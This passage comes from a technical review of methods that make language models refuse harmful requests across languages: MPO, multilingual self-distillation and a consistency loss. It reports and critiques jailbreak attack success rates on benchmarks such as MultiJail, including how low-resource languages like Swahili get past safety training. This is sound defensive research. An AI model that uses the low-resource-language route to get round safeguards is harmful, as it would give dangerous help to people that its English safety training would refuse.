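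Automatic scoring adds some uncertainty. Zhao and colleagues cite a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 between this kind of scoring and human raters (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance), but that figure comes from the team that created MultiJail, so it does not directly measure how well GPT-4o judged the answers in this experiment. The scoring also can't distinguish a refusal in Swahili from one in English, because GPT-4o translates everything into English before classifying.

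### How much the English gap matters

Zhao and colleagues attribute the results to the high-quality supervision that English provides for each individual prompt. To test this on Llama, they replaced the English gap with another language's gap or a fixed number. The table lists these runs in order of target size. Where a language serves as the anchor, its average gap is in brackets. MT-Bench scores are averages over English and the six target languages.

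| Target for the gap | MultiJail ASR (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.91 | 5.17 |
| Bengali as anchor (0.04) | 58.20 | not reported |
| Swahili as anchor (0.05) | 44.50 | not reported |
| Fixed at 0.1 | 56.91 | 4.82 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 21.17 | 5.09 |
| Arabic as anchor (0.60) | 16.99 | not reported |
| Fixed at 1.0 | 7.20 | 4.99 |
| Fixed at 1.58 | 5.13 | 5.17 |
| English as anchor (1.58) | 5.98 | 5.25 |
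| Fixed at 2.0 | 2.12 | 4.47 |
| Fixed at 5.0 | 3.23 | 4.69 |

Using Arabic, Bengali or Swahili as the anchor gives roughly the same result as a fixed target the size of that language's average gap. This explanation of their poor results is simpler and fits better than the paper's conclusion that English provides a more reliable signal. Arabic, with an average gap of 0.60, falls between the runs fixed at 0.5 and 1.0, and it still cut the average ASR by nearly half. Bengali and Swahili supply targets close to zero, which train the model to stop favoring refusals. With Bengali as the anchor, the ASR in Arabic rose from 16.83% to 51.75%, as one would expect if a positive weight shrinks the gap.

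The most informative run fixed the target at 1.58, the average English gap in the training data. It had a slightly lower ASR than MPO, although the paper says that it brought only limited gains, and MPO scored slightly higher on MT-Bench. Both differences are small, with the 0.85 points in ASR corresponding to about 16 of 1,890 answers. The fixed target did better in Bengali and MPO did better in Swahili. So there is little evidence that setting a separate target for each prompt improves on using one number for all of them. The English gap is still useful for choosing that number, since the ASR was somewhat higher at 1.0 and the MT-Bench score fell sharply at 2.0.

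The Qwen results complicate this explanation. Zhao and colleagues treat both English and Chinese as dominant languages in that model, and the 30.32% in the results table comes from using Chinese as the anchor. With English as the anchor, the average ASR was 35.61%, hardly better than without training and worse than the best competing method's 33.18%. The average gaps were 1.87 in English and 1.81 in Chinese, so their size can't explain the difference in ASR.

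Freezing the English gap was essential on Llama. Computing it from the model being trained instead raised the average ASR to about 65%, twice the rate without training. Both gaps can then change, and the loss is also zero if both shrink to zero. The same change raised MPO's ASR much less on the other models, from 6.77% to 7.99% on Gemma and from 30.32% to 35.08% on Qwen.

The researchers also varied the other parts of the loss on Llama. Without the penalty on English hidden states, the average ASR was even lower, at 4.87%, but the MT-Bench score fell from 5.25 to 4.86. The penalty therefore protects general ability but makes the model slightly less safe. A variant with a Kullback–Leibler penalty, the more common way to limit drift, had an ASR of 42.06%, and a variant without length averaging had 45.13%. The researchers argue that the Kullback–Leibler penalty restricts training too much. That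 would explain why a model hardly changed, but not why this model became less safe than it was before training.

Translation quality mattered less for MPO than for the other methods. The researchers retranslated the data with three versions of NLLB, a family of open translation models, ranging from 600 million to 3.3 billion parameters. MPO had the lowest ASR with all three, while the other methods' results varied considerably. MPO also still outperformed the other methods when the number of pairs per language rose from 100 to 400, and some of those methods got worse with more data.

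The reason MPO tolerates noise is less clear. Zhao and colleagues credit the English gap, which does not depend on translation. But the model still trains on translated pairs, and the loss does not filter out bad ones. If a translator garbles both responses so badly that the model can't tell them apart, their gap is close to zero and the pair gets one of the largest weights. The finite target limits how far such a pair can push the model, which may be enough in practice.

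### Whether equal margins bring equal safety

MPO assumes that if a model prefers safe responses as strongly in Swahili as in English, it will be equally safe in both. The correlation between gap and ASR does not establish this, because it covers only six languages per model and the languages with small gaps are mostly those with little pretraining text. A model may have a small gap and a high ASR in Bengali simply because it was trained on little Bengali text, in which case enlarging the gap may not make it safer.

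The runs with fixed targets are better evidence because the researchers set the target themselves. As the target rose from 0.1 to 2.0, the average ASR fell at every step, from 56.91% to 2.12%. Training a model toward a larger gap therefore does make it safer, at least on Llama. But this doesn't show that equal gaps produce equal safety, and several of the measurements suggest that they don't:

- Gemma and Qwen had almost the same gap in Arabic, 0.76 and 0.78, but their ASRs were 4% and 20%.
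- Llama's gap was 1.58 in English and 0.60 in Arabic, while the ASRs differed by only 6 points. Between Chinese and Korean, the gap differed by 0.07 and the ASR by 28 points.
- After training with MPO, Llama's ASR on MultiJail was 0.95% in Chinese, 1.90% in Arabic, 10.79% in Swahili and 12.38% in Bengali. All four rates were below the original English rate of 14.60%, although the loss aims only to match the original English gap.

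The model also became safer in English, where its ASR fell from 14.60% to 2.22%, even though the only term that involves its current English behavior is meant to keep that behavior unchanged. Training on hundreds of translated refusals probably makes the model more inclined to refuse in general. This lowers the ASR, but it also means that MPO does more than transfer English behavior, which makes the lack of an over-refusal test a more serious gap.

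The connection is loose partly because the gap compares two responses that the model didn't write. A model can give a translated refusal a higher probability than a translated harmful answer and then generate something different from both. Qwen had a positive gap in Swahili, so on average it gave the refusals higher probability, yet 98% of its own answers failed the safety test.

Averaging over tokens also makes the gap harder to compare across languages. Many models split Bengali text into more tokens than English text with the same meaning. If two translated responses differ in total log-probability by as much as the English originals but contain twice as many tokens, their gap will be half as large. Some of the difference between 1.58 and 0.04 may therefore come from tokenization. The wording of the refusals may also contribute, because the English refusal in the training data is the model's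 own output, which naturally has a high probability, while the Bengali one is Google's translation of it.

These experiments also leave it unclear how well MPO works in held-out languages. The MultiJail and AdvBench-X tests covered only languages in the training data. CSRT mixes in other languages, but a prompt partly in English or Chinese is a weak test of MPO's performance in them.

### Choosing preference pairs by comparison with English

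In the main experiment, a translation system wrote every response in the target languages. The model can instead write several responses in the target language itself, and its English answers can be used to decide which are better. MAPO (2024) does this with a separate translation model, which estimates how likely each response is as a translation of the English answer. It then treats the most likely response as preferred and the least likely as rejected.

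Zhao and colleagues trained Llama on pairs of this kind and got an average ASR of 16.42% with DPO and 4.69% with MPO. MPO's ASR was higher with Google's translations, at 5.98%, so it does not strictly need translated responses. It still needs translated prompts and, in this version, a translation model to score the answers. The gap between the methods was larger with pairs from LIDR, in which the model translates its own English data. DPO with an added term that makes the preferred response more probable had an ASR of 34.45%, which is worse than no training, while MPO had 5.61%.

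Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) observe in *CM-Align* that English answers can also be wrong, and a wrong answer is a poor standard for judging answers in other languages. Their method samples 30 answers to each prompt in every language and uses the English answer that agrees most with the other English answers as the reference. In each other language, the answer most consistent with this reference becomes the preferred response, and the least consistent becomes the rejected one. The model then trains on these pairs with DPO. The method compares answers by their final number for math problems, by code similarity for programming tasks, and by the similarity of their embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning) for general instructions.

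On a ten-language math test, CM-Align raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B from 58.80% to 65.12%. In the five held-out languages, accuracy rose from 53.28% to 60.00%. Choosing the English reference at random gave an average of 62.04%, so about half of the improvement depended on choosing a good reference. Measuring consistency by the embeddings of the math answers instead of their final numbers reduced accuracy even more, to 57.76%, which is below that of the original model.

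*LaCoMSA* (Tran, O'Sullivan and Nguyen, 2026) scores answers by comparing the model's own hidden states, so it needs no outside model. It takes these from a middle layer, where answers to the same question tend to lie close together whatever their language. A French answer's score, for example, is its average cosine similarity to ten English answers that the model wrote to the same prompt. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers can then serve as pairs for DPO.

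This score is flawed because an English answer to a French prompt also gets a high score. When the researchers used it alone, the share of answers in the right language fell from 81% to 20% after two rounds of training, and for prompts in Spanish, Russian, German and French it was below 1.5%. LaCoMSA therefore multiplies the score by a weight computed from the last layer, where hidden states group by language. The weight is lower for answers that are closer to typical English text than to typical text in the prompt's language. With this weight, 91% of answers were in the right language, and the average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on general instructions rose from 12.27% to 19.08%. Without it, the win rate fell to 6.37%.

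No published work has tested CM-Align or LaCoMSA on safety, and LaCoMSA's training covered only English, Spanish, Russian, German and French. On harmful prompts, both methods would depend on the model sometimes refusing in the target language. If a model never refuses a given prompt in Yoruba, all of its sampled answers comply, and DPO will train it to prefer one harmful answer over another. The drift into English that Tran and colleagues encountered also matters for safety. After English-only refusal training, Krasnodębska and colleagues' 8B model often stopped answering in the prompt's language, and a scoring method based only on meaning would reward that.

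## Self-distillation from the model's own English behavior

MPO trains on pairs of responses in the target language, most of them machine-translated. Self-distillation takes its training signal from the model's own behavior when given an English prompt. An early version, SDRRL, trains the model on translations of its own English answers. A newer version, Multilingual Self-Distillation (MSD), needs no written responses. It gives a frozen copy of the model both the English prompt and its translation, and uses the copy's next-token probabilities as the training target. MSD cut the average attack success rate of Llama-3-8B on MultiJail from 21.21% to 2.03%.

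### Training on translated English answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multilingual Capabilities of Large Language Models through Self-Distillation from Resource-Rich Languages*, introduced SDRRL to improve general ability. They tested reading comprehension, translation, summarization and question answering, but not safety. The procedure has five steps:

1. Llama-2-7B answers English questions from Alpaca, an instruction dataset from Stanford. The training set draws equally on these answers and on the dataset's own reference answers.
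2. A translation model, NLLB-3.3B, translates the questions and answers into the target language. An automatic quality check discards poor translations.
3. The researchers combine the two languages in all four ways: question and answer both in English, both in the target language, or one in each.
4. A program replaces some words in the questions with their dictionary translations, each with a probability of 15%.
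5. A small set of genuine parallel sentences supplies translation and sentence-completion exercises, so that the model also trains on natural text in the target language.

The model then trains on all of this with the ordinary SFT loss. The researchers repeated the procedure for 14 target languages, including Czech, Korean and Indonesian. Average accuracy on BELEBELE, a multiple-choice reading test, was 50.58% with SDRRL, compared with 48.28% after SFT on translated reference answers and 45.58% after SFT in English alone. SDRRL also gave slightly higher accuracy in English than either alternative.

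Most of the advantage over plain translation came from the model's own answers. When Zhang and colleagues left them out and kept the other steps, accuracy in the target languages fell to 48.59%. This is probably because a model's own answers, even in translation, stay closer to its existing knowledge and style than answers from another source.

Applied to safety, SDRRL would translate the model's English refusals and train the model to give them in the target language. This removes the need to collect refusals, but a translation system still writes the text that the model imitates. A written answer also records only one token at each position and omits the probabilities that the model assigns to all possible tokens. MSD uses these probabilities directly, and it reduced the ASR more than SDRRL did in the MSD paper's own tests on harmful prompts.

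### A teacher with the English prompt

Qin, Wang and colleagues describe MSD in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, which uses the same model as student and teacher. The student receives only the prompt in the target language, $x^{t}$, as in normal use. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, receives the same prompt, its English version $x^{\text{en}}$, and an instruction $C$ to reason in English and then answer in the target language. If the model recognizes the request as harmful in English, this added context should produce a refusal that the target-language prompt alone does not.

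Both copies then process the same response $y$, and at each position $n$ they predict the next token from the tokens before it, $y_{<n}$. The loss is the average difference between their predictions:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{n=1}^{|y|} D_{\text{KL}}\Big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x^{t}, y_{<n})\,\Big\|\,p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x^{t}, x^{\text{en}}, C, y_{<n})\Big)\right]$$

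Only the student's weights change. Because both copies score the same response, the problem of matching English tokens to Swahili ones does not arise.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is not symmetric, and MSD uses the version known as reverse KL, with the student's distribution first:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_S\,\|\,p_T) = \sum_v p_S(v)\,\log\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}$$

Reverse KL is large when the student gives a high probability to a token $v$ to which the teacher gives a low probability. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that opens a refusal and one that opens a harmful answer. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Reverse KL is then 1.36, and forward KL, with the teacher first, is 1.15. If the teacher's probabilities are instead 0.99 and 0.01, reverse KL rises to 3.19 but forward KL only to 1.54. Reverse KL therefore penalizes harmful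 openings most when the teacher gives them almost no probability.

The average attack success rate on MultiJail was modestly lower with reverse KL than with forward KL. It was 2.03% compared with 2.67% for Llama-3-8B, and 10.04% compared with 12.79% for Qwen-3-8B.

### Sampling from the student or the teacher

The response $y$ comes from the student copy in on-policy MSD and from the teacher copy in off-policy MSD. The two versions give the same training signal at the first token because no response text precedes it. After that, on-policy training covers the mistakes the student makes. If the student begins to comply with a request in Bengali, the teacher's probabilities show which tokens the model would favor at each position if it had the English prompt. Off-policy training mostly covers responses that are already safe, so the student gets little practice in recovering after it has begun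 to comply.

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied the same design without the cross-lingual part. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model with a safety instruction in its prompt. On 500 harmful examples, the difference between the teacher's predictions and those of the original Qwen3-0.6B peaked within the first 10 tokens and faded after about 30. It was especially large at words such as "Sure" and "Here" that open a compliant answer.

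They argue that SFT on fixed responses weights every token equally and so dilutes the few that decide whether the model refuses or complies. In their tests, on-policy training balanced safety and reasoning better than SFT on safe responses written by the same model, most clearly in small models. Off-policy MSD differs slightly from that SFT baseline because it compares full probability distributions instead of imitating single tokens.

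In on-policy training, the teacher has to continue from what the student has written, so once the student is several sentences into a harmful answer, the teacher may continue it. *EOPSA* (2026), which concerns safety training for reasoning models, describes this as a collapse of the teacher's supervision late in a response. The damage is limited because the signal is concentrated in the early tokens, but the later tokens still add noise to an unweighted average.

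### Weighting the tokens

MSD gives more weight to positions where the teacher is confident and the student disagrees. Qin and colleagues call this dual-perspective safety weighting. The first factor measures the teacher's confidence. It takes the $K$ tokens that the teacher considers most likely, rescales their probabilities $\bar p_T$ so that they sum to 1, and computes their entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread:

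$$w^{T} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_{v}\bar p_T(v)\log \bar p_T(v)}{\log K}$$

The result is 1 if the teacher is certain and 0 if all $K$ tokens are equally likely. The second factor is the probability that the student does not give to $y^*$, the teacher's most likely token:

$$w^{S} = 1 - p_S(y^*)$$

The main experiments used $K = 32$, but $K = 2$ makes the calculation easier to follow. If the teacher's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, their entropy is 0.325. Dividing by $\log 2 = 0.693$ gives 0.47, so $w^T$ is 0.53. If the student gives the teacher's preferred token a probability of 0.2, $w^S$ is 0.8 and the product $w^T w^S$ is 0.42. If the student gives that token 0.95 instead, the product is 0.03. If the teacher's probabilities are equal, $w^T$ is zero, so the product is zero whatever the student predicts.

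The weights are then scaled so that they average 1 over the response:

$$\tilde w_n = |y|\,\frac{w_n}{\sum_j w_j}$$

If a response has three tokens with products of 0.42, 0.03 and 0, their final weights are about 2.8, 0.2 and 0, so training focuses almost entirely on the first token. Each weight multiplies the KL term at its position and is held constant when the gradient is computed.

Nothing in these formulas refers to safety. To check whether safety-critical tokens get higher weights, the researchers had GPT-4o mark the safety-critical parts of responses to 1,000 training questions, without showing it the weights. Before scaling, safety-critical tokens had an average weight of 0.189 on Qwen-3-8B, compared with 0.112 for other tokens, and 0.182 on Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.117. Safety-critical tokens therefore get about 1.6 times as much weight on average, but other tokens are still weighted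 too.

The weighting should help with the late collapse of supervision. The first factor is small when the teacher is unsure how to continue a harmful answer, and the second is small when the teacher confidently continues it and the student agrees. But the weighting could worsen another problem that *EOPSA* identifies. The extra instructions also change the teacher's style, so the teacher will also disagree with the student on tokens where it is confident about style. Those tokens get a high weight even though they have nothing to do with refusing. For instance, a teacher told to reason in English may be almost certain that the next word is English.

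*RP-OPSD* (2026), a related method for reasoning in low-resource languages, reduces this problem by comparing two versions of the teacher. Both receive the question in two languages and the same partial response, but only one also receives a worked solution in English. The effect of the added English question largely cancels out, so the remaining difference shows at which positions in the response the solution matters. The method relies more on the teacher at those positions and keeps the student close to a frozen reference model elsewhere.

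Most of MSD's improvement comes from on-policy training, and the weighting adds a smaller gain. On-policy training without the weighting reduced Llama-3-8B's average ASR on MultiJail to 3.33%, and adding the weighting reduced it to 2.03%. On Qwen-3-8B, the weighting reduced ASR from 11.09% to 10.04%. Two existing weighting schemes, ToDi and AdaKD, gave 10.87% and 12.18% on Qwen-3-8B, so a poor choice of weights can be worse than none.

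### Results in trained and held-out languages

The training prompts came from XSafety and were in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. Qin and colleagues updated all the weights of each model and tested it in ten languages, six of which were not used in this training. The table gives the ASR of Llama-3-8B on MultiJail, in percent, with invalid answers counted as successful attacks.

| Language | In training data | Before | Off-policy MSD | On-policy MSD |
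|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | yes | 2.54 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Chinese | yes | 10.79 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Arabic | yes | 11.43 | 1.59 | 1.27 |
| Bengali | yes | 13.97 | 0.63 | 2.22 |
| Italian | no | 22.54 | 2.86 | 1.27 |
| Vietnamese | no | 13.65 | 1.27 | 1.59 |
| Korean | no | 17.46 | 1.90 | 1.27 |
| Thai | no | 10.79 | 2.22 | 1.90 |
| Javanese | no | 39.37 | 11.11 | 5.08 |
| Swahili | no | 69.52 | 6.03 | 4.13 |
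| **Average** | | **21.21** | **2.92** | **2.03** |

With on-policy training, successful Swahili attacks fell from 219 of 315 prompts to 13, although the training data contained no Swahili. The average attack success rate over the six held-out languages fell from 28.9% to 2.5%. Javanese and Swahili remained the least safe languages, but their gap with English shrank to less than five percentage points.

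The researchers also measured the average KL divergence between the student's and teacher's predictions before and after training. On Llama-3-8B, it fell by 34% in the training languages and by 30% in the held-out ones. The similar drop in held-out languages supports the idea of a shared mechanism. ASR fell much more, as one would expect if a few early tokens determine whether a response is a refusal.

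Results for the other models were less uniform. The next table gives MultiJail ASRs in percent, averaged over the ten languages except in the second column, which shows the original model's ASR in English alone.

| Model | Before, English only | Before | Teacher | Off-policy MSD | On-policy MSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.95 | 22.03 | 0.32 | 8.86 | 2.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.54 | 21.21 | 3.75 | 2.92 | 2.03 |
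| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.30 | 20.26 | 5.82 | 10.41 | 5.94 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 13.65 | 21.68 | 5.68 | 9.90 | 10.04 |

On-policy training was much better than off-policy training on Llama-2 and Qwen-2.5, slightly better on Llama-3 and about equal on Qwen-3. The average for Qwen-3 stayed high mainly because of Swahili, in which most of the model's answers were invalid.

In three of the four models, the teacher was safer across ten languages than the original model was in English, so the extra context does more than restore the model's English behavior. The instruction to reason before answering probably makes the teacher safer by itself, and the student learns this added safety too.

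On Llama-3, the student even became safer than its teacher. Reverse KL might explain this, because it favors the teacher's most likely behavior, so a student can learn to refuse every time from a teacher that refuses nine times out of ten. The student may also have become more inclined to refuse anything that resembles a sensitive request. Qin and colleagues name over-refusal as a separate concern but give no refusal rates for harmless prompts. Their training data are poorly suited to preventing it, since XSafety is a set of safety tests and MSD adds no ordinary requests. Fu and colleagues mix harmless prompts into their training and give the teacher a separate instruction that encourages it to help with them. MSD could do the same.

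On-policy training preserved general ability. On MMMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test in 15 languages, Llama-3-8B scored 48.17% before training and 48.16% after. On MGSM, a set of grade-school math problems in 11 languages, its score rose from 56.04% to 58.11%.

Qwen-3-8B's math score rose from 64.87% to 74.04%, probably because the original model had lost points for the format or length of its answers, not because its reasoning improved. Its English math score before training was only 51.6%, far below the 90% of the older Qwen-2.5-7B, and ordinary SFT on refusals raised Qwen-3-8B's score to 92.8%.

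### What the teacher needs to see

To find out which part of the teacher's context matters, the researchers removed the English prompt or the reasoning instruction. They also tried giving the teacher a ready-made refusal instead, much as earlier forms of self-distillation give it the correct answer. All runs in the table used on-policy training, and all figures are percentages.

| Teacher's extra context | Llama-3-8B, MultiJail ASR | Llama-3-8B, MMMLU | Qwen-3-8B, MultiJail ASR | Qwen-3-8B, MMMLU |
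|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.21 | 48.17 | 21.68 | 64.65 |
| Ready-made refusal | 11.55 | 18.58 | 11.71 | 66.74 |
| English prompt only | 6.98 | 30.31 | 15.59 | 66.18 |
| Reasoning instruction only | 8.00 | 34.56 | 11.59 | 67.19 |
| English prompt and instruction | 2.03 | 48.16 | 10.04 | 66.76 |

The full context gave the lowest ASR on both models. On Qwen-3, the instruction alone produced most of the improvement, perhaps because a model told to reason in English can translate the prompt for itself. On Llama-3, the English prompt helped slightly more than the instruction, and the combination worked far better than either alone.

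With the ready-made refusals, Llama-3's MMMLU score fell from 48.17% to 18.58%. Random guessing on a four-option test would score 25%, so the trained model probably failed to give a usable answer to many questions. Qin and colleagues suggest that when the teacher has the answer in its prompt, the student learns to produce refusals without learning when they are appropriate.

That explanation is incomplete, because the score also fell sharply when the teacher had only the English prompt or only the instruction, neither of which contains an answer. Qwen-3's score didn't fall in any version. Llama-3 also lost much of its general ability under several other training methods in the same experiments, and SFT lowered its MMMLU score to 17.65%. Llama-3 seems unusually prone to losing general ability during training, and the experiments don't show why giving the teacher the full context prevents this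 loss.

Using a larger teacher did not make up for the lack of English context. When Qwen3-8B learned from Qwen3-32B's predictions on its own responses, its average ASR on MultiJail was 12.07%. With its own frozen copy as the teacher and no token weighting, the average was 11.09%. This is a small difference on one model, but it means a developer may not need a stronger model as the teacher.

Chinese also worked as the anchor on Qwen-3, though not as well as English. With on-policy training, the average ASR was 11.79% when the teacher received Chinese prompts and a Chinese reasoning instruction, compared with 10.04% for English. English was the better anchor even though the original model was safer in Chinese (6.35%) than in English (13.65%). A low ASR in the original model is therefore not enough to identify the best anchor language. In the MPO experiments on the older Qwen2.5, Chinese was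 the better anchor.

The last test concerned the frozen teacher. Some self-distillation methods let the teacher slowly follow the student, by replacing its weights after each step with a mixture:

$$\theta_T \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\theta_T + \alpha\,\theta_S$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the original weights make up less than half of the mixture after 14 steps. On Qwen-3 this raised the average ASR to 35.49%, well above the untrained model's 21.68%, and reduced the MMMLU score from 66.76% to 58.46%. With $\alpha = 0.01$ the ASR was 12.03%, still worse than with a frozen teacher, although about a point better on a second benchmark made from PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. MPO had a similar problem on Llama when its English target could change during training. A target that changes with the student picks up the student's errors and can no longer correct them.

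### Costs and assumptions

MSD saves money on data, but extra computing offsets some of the saving. Qin and colleagues estimate that using GPT-4o to generate the responses for their experiments cost $650 for SFT and $1,200 for the preference methods. MSD doesn't need these responses, but the student must generate new ones during training and the teacher must score them. One pass through the data took 2.1 hours for Llama-3-8B on a single GPU, compared with 1.05 hours for SFT and 1.35 for DPO. When each method was limited to 30 minutes, MSD still reached an average ASR of 2.69%, compared with 12.28% for SFT and 11.09% for DPO.

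The method assumes that the model already has strong safeguards in English and can follow the instructions in the teacher's prompt. If the model doesn't refuse a request even when it sees the English version, the teacher will train the student to comply. All four models in the experiments had gone through safety training, so it is unclear how much weaker the English safeguards can be before the method fails. Fu and colleagues propose a check that takes little compute and can be run before training. It measures the teacher flip rate, the share of harmful prompts for which the added context turns the frozen model's unsafe answer into a safe one. They compared three contexts with flip rates between 9% and 78% on three models, and on each model a higher rate led to a safer student.

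MSD also depends on good translations of the prompts. Mistranslation can cause over-refusal here too: if a harmful English prompt becomes harmless in translation, the teacher may still refuse because it is given the English version. In the published results, professional translators had proofread the XSafety prompts in two rounds. Nobody has reported how MSD performs with raw machine translation, which is what a developer would have for most low-resource languages.

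The teacher must also be able to write in the target language. *Crosslingual On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multilingual Reasoning* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2026) tested a close relative of MSD on math in 17 African languages. The teacher receives the problem and a worked solution in English, but teacher and student both have to reason in the African language. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 12 attempts was correct. By this measure, Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 19.41% to 23.55%, with large gains in Ewe (9.6% to 22.4%) and Zulu (16.0% to 27.6%). The score in Igbo rose only from 3.6% to 4.0%, and in Swahili, the model's best language by far, it fell slightly.

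Liu and colleagues found that their 4B and 8B models reached their best scores after a few updates and then got worse. They suspect that the teacher is unreliable in languages the model barely knows, so further training copies its errors. Safety training may be less affected, because refusing takes far less command of a language than solving a math problem. But MSD's tests included no language as poorly supported as Igbo.

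## Consistency losses on translated prompts

A consistency loss works on a model's hidden states, whereas MPO and self-distillation compare the probabilities the model gives to responses. It needs only translated prompts. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added such a loss, called the Multi-Lingual Consistency (MLC) loss, to DPO on English data. On Qwen2.5-7B, adding MLC raised the average safety rate over ten languages from 66.44% with English DPO alone to 95.94%. Much of the improvement in low-resource languages seems to come from the model answering in English, and the researchers did not test whether the model also refuses more harmless requests.

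### How the loss works

The training data hold each prompt in $m$ languages. The model reads all $m$ versions, and the hidden state at the last token of each version, $h^{(\ell)}$, represents the whole prompt. A linear projection turns this hidden state into a shorter vector, which MLC then scales to length 1:

$$r^{(\ell)} = W h^{(\ell)} + b \qquad z^{(\ell)} = \frac{r^{(\ell)}}{\lVert r^{(\ell)}\rVert} \qquad Z = \big[z^{(1)}, \dots, z^{(m)}\big]$$

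The projection's weights $W$ and $b$ are trained together with the model. The vectors form the columns of a matrix $Z$, which has singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$. These numbers measure how strongly the columns extend along a set of perpendicular directions. If all the columns point the same way, only $\sigma_1$ is above zero. The loss treats the singular values as inputs to a softmax and rewards the model for putting most of the weight on the largest:

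$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = -\log\frac{\exp(\sigma_1/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\exp(\sigma_j/\tau)} \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the softmax favors the largest value, and training averages the consistency loss over the prompts in a batch. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ is the safety loss on English data. MPO and MSD take their English target from a frozen copy of the model, but MLC can change the English vector as well as the others, so only the alignment loss preserves the English refusals.

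### Why one large singular value means similar vectors

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its columns. A nonzero matrix has rank 1 exactly when its columns are collinear, meaning that they are all multiples of one vector $u$ and lie on a single line through the origin. Rank 1 is the goal for a matrix whose columns represent a prompt and its translations.

A standard result, the Eckart–Young theorem, gives the distance from any matrix to the nearest rank-1 matrix $\tilde Z$. The nearest one keeps the largest singular value and drops the rest, so the squared distance is the sum of the squares that were dropped. Because each of the $m$ columns has length 1, all the squared singular values add up to $m$:

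$$\min_{\operatorname{rank}\tilde Z = 1}\lVert Z - \tilde Z\rVert_F^2 = \sigma_2^2 + \dots + \sigma_m^2 = m - \sigma_1^2$$

Bringing $Z$ closer to rank 1 is thus the same as making $\sigma_1$ larger. For columns of length 1, $\sigma_1$ can't exceed $\sqrt m$, or about 3.16 for ten languages. Bu and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that they add the softmax because maximizing $\sigma_1$ directly is unbounded. The softmax does, however, change how strongly the loss pulls on vectors that are already similar.

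With two languages, the singular values follow directly from the cosine similarity $c$ between the two vectors. The matrix of their inner products is

$$Z^\top Z = \begin{pmatrix}1 & c\\ c & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are $1+c$ and $1-c$, and the singular values are their square roots, $\sqrt{1+c}$ and $\sqrt{1-c}$ if $c$ is not negative. The loss is then:

| Cosine $c$ | $\sigma_1$ | $\sigma_2$ | Loss at $\tau = 1$ | Loss at $\tau = 0.2$ |
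|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 1.38 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.001 |

At a temperature of 1, raising the cosine similarity by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.005, whether the similarity starts at 0.2 or 0.9. At a temperature of 0.2, which Bu and colleagues recommend, the same increase lowers the loss by 0.014 when the similarity starts at 0.2 but by only 0.0005 when it starts at 0.9. A low temperature therefore makes the loss act mainly on translations that the model represents very differently, with little effect once they are similar.

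Collinear vectors can also point in opposite directions. A cosine of −1 gives the same singular values as a cosine of 1, so the loss would push two vectors with a negative cosine further apart. *Principled Multimodal Representation Learning* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduced the loss to align video, sound and text, and explicitly assumes that no two vectors for the same item have a negative cosine. Bu and colleagues plot the average similarities between languages in Qwen on a scale from 0.2 to 1, so negative cosines are probably rare in practice.

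### Results on trained languages

Bu and colleagues trained on 2,835 English preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, each with a safe and an unsafe response. GPT-4o translated the prompts, but not the responses, into nine languages. They tested on 180 other prompts from the same dataset. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 10, and scores above 5 counted as safe. The table shows the percentage of safe answers for Qwen2.5-7B.

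| Language | Before | English DPO | English DPO and MLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.33 | 99.44 | 99.44 |
| Chinese | 96.11 | 98.33 | 96.67 |
| Russian | 93.33 | 97.22 | 97.78 |
| Japanese | 92.22 | 97.78 | 98.33 |
| Arabic | 93.89 | 96.11 | 98.33 |
| Bengali | 53.33 | 70.56 | 95.00 |
| Urdu | 33.89 | 50.56 | 92.78 |
| Pashto | 21.11 | 30.00 | 91.11 |
| Kurdish | 12.22 | 17.22 | 97.22 |
| Swahili | 6.11 | 7.22 | 92.78 |
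| **Average** | **59.55** | **66.44** | **95.94** |

English DPO raised the number of safe Swahili answers from 11 to 13 out of 180, and adding MLC raised it to 167. The share of language pairs with the same outcome on a given prompt also rose, from 54% with DPO alone to 97% with MLC added. MLC had a higher average safety rate than the researchers' own runs of MPO and SDRRL on the same data.

Gemma-2-9B initially scored above 92% in eight of the ten languages, but 41.11% in Pashto and 18.89% in Kurdish. English DPO left its average almost unchanged at 81.52%, while MLC raised it to 96.83%, with 95.00% in both Pashto and Kurdish.

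Many of Qwen's answers before training were probably nonsense, which would help explain its low starting rates. On MultiJail in Swahili, Bu and colleagues report an ASR of only 30.79% for the untrained model, compared with 98.10% for the same model in the MPO experiments, which counted irrelevant answers as successful attacks. Bu and colleagues' judge labelled invalid answers separately, so the two figures would be consistent if most of the model's Swahili answers were invalid. An example they print supports this. When asked in Swahili which country to bomb, the untrained model named Kenya and then produced a barely coherent sentence about maize, water and cooking. MLC may therefore have replaced a lot of broken text with refusals, which is still an improvement but a different one from stopping harmful help.

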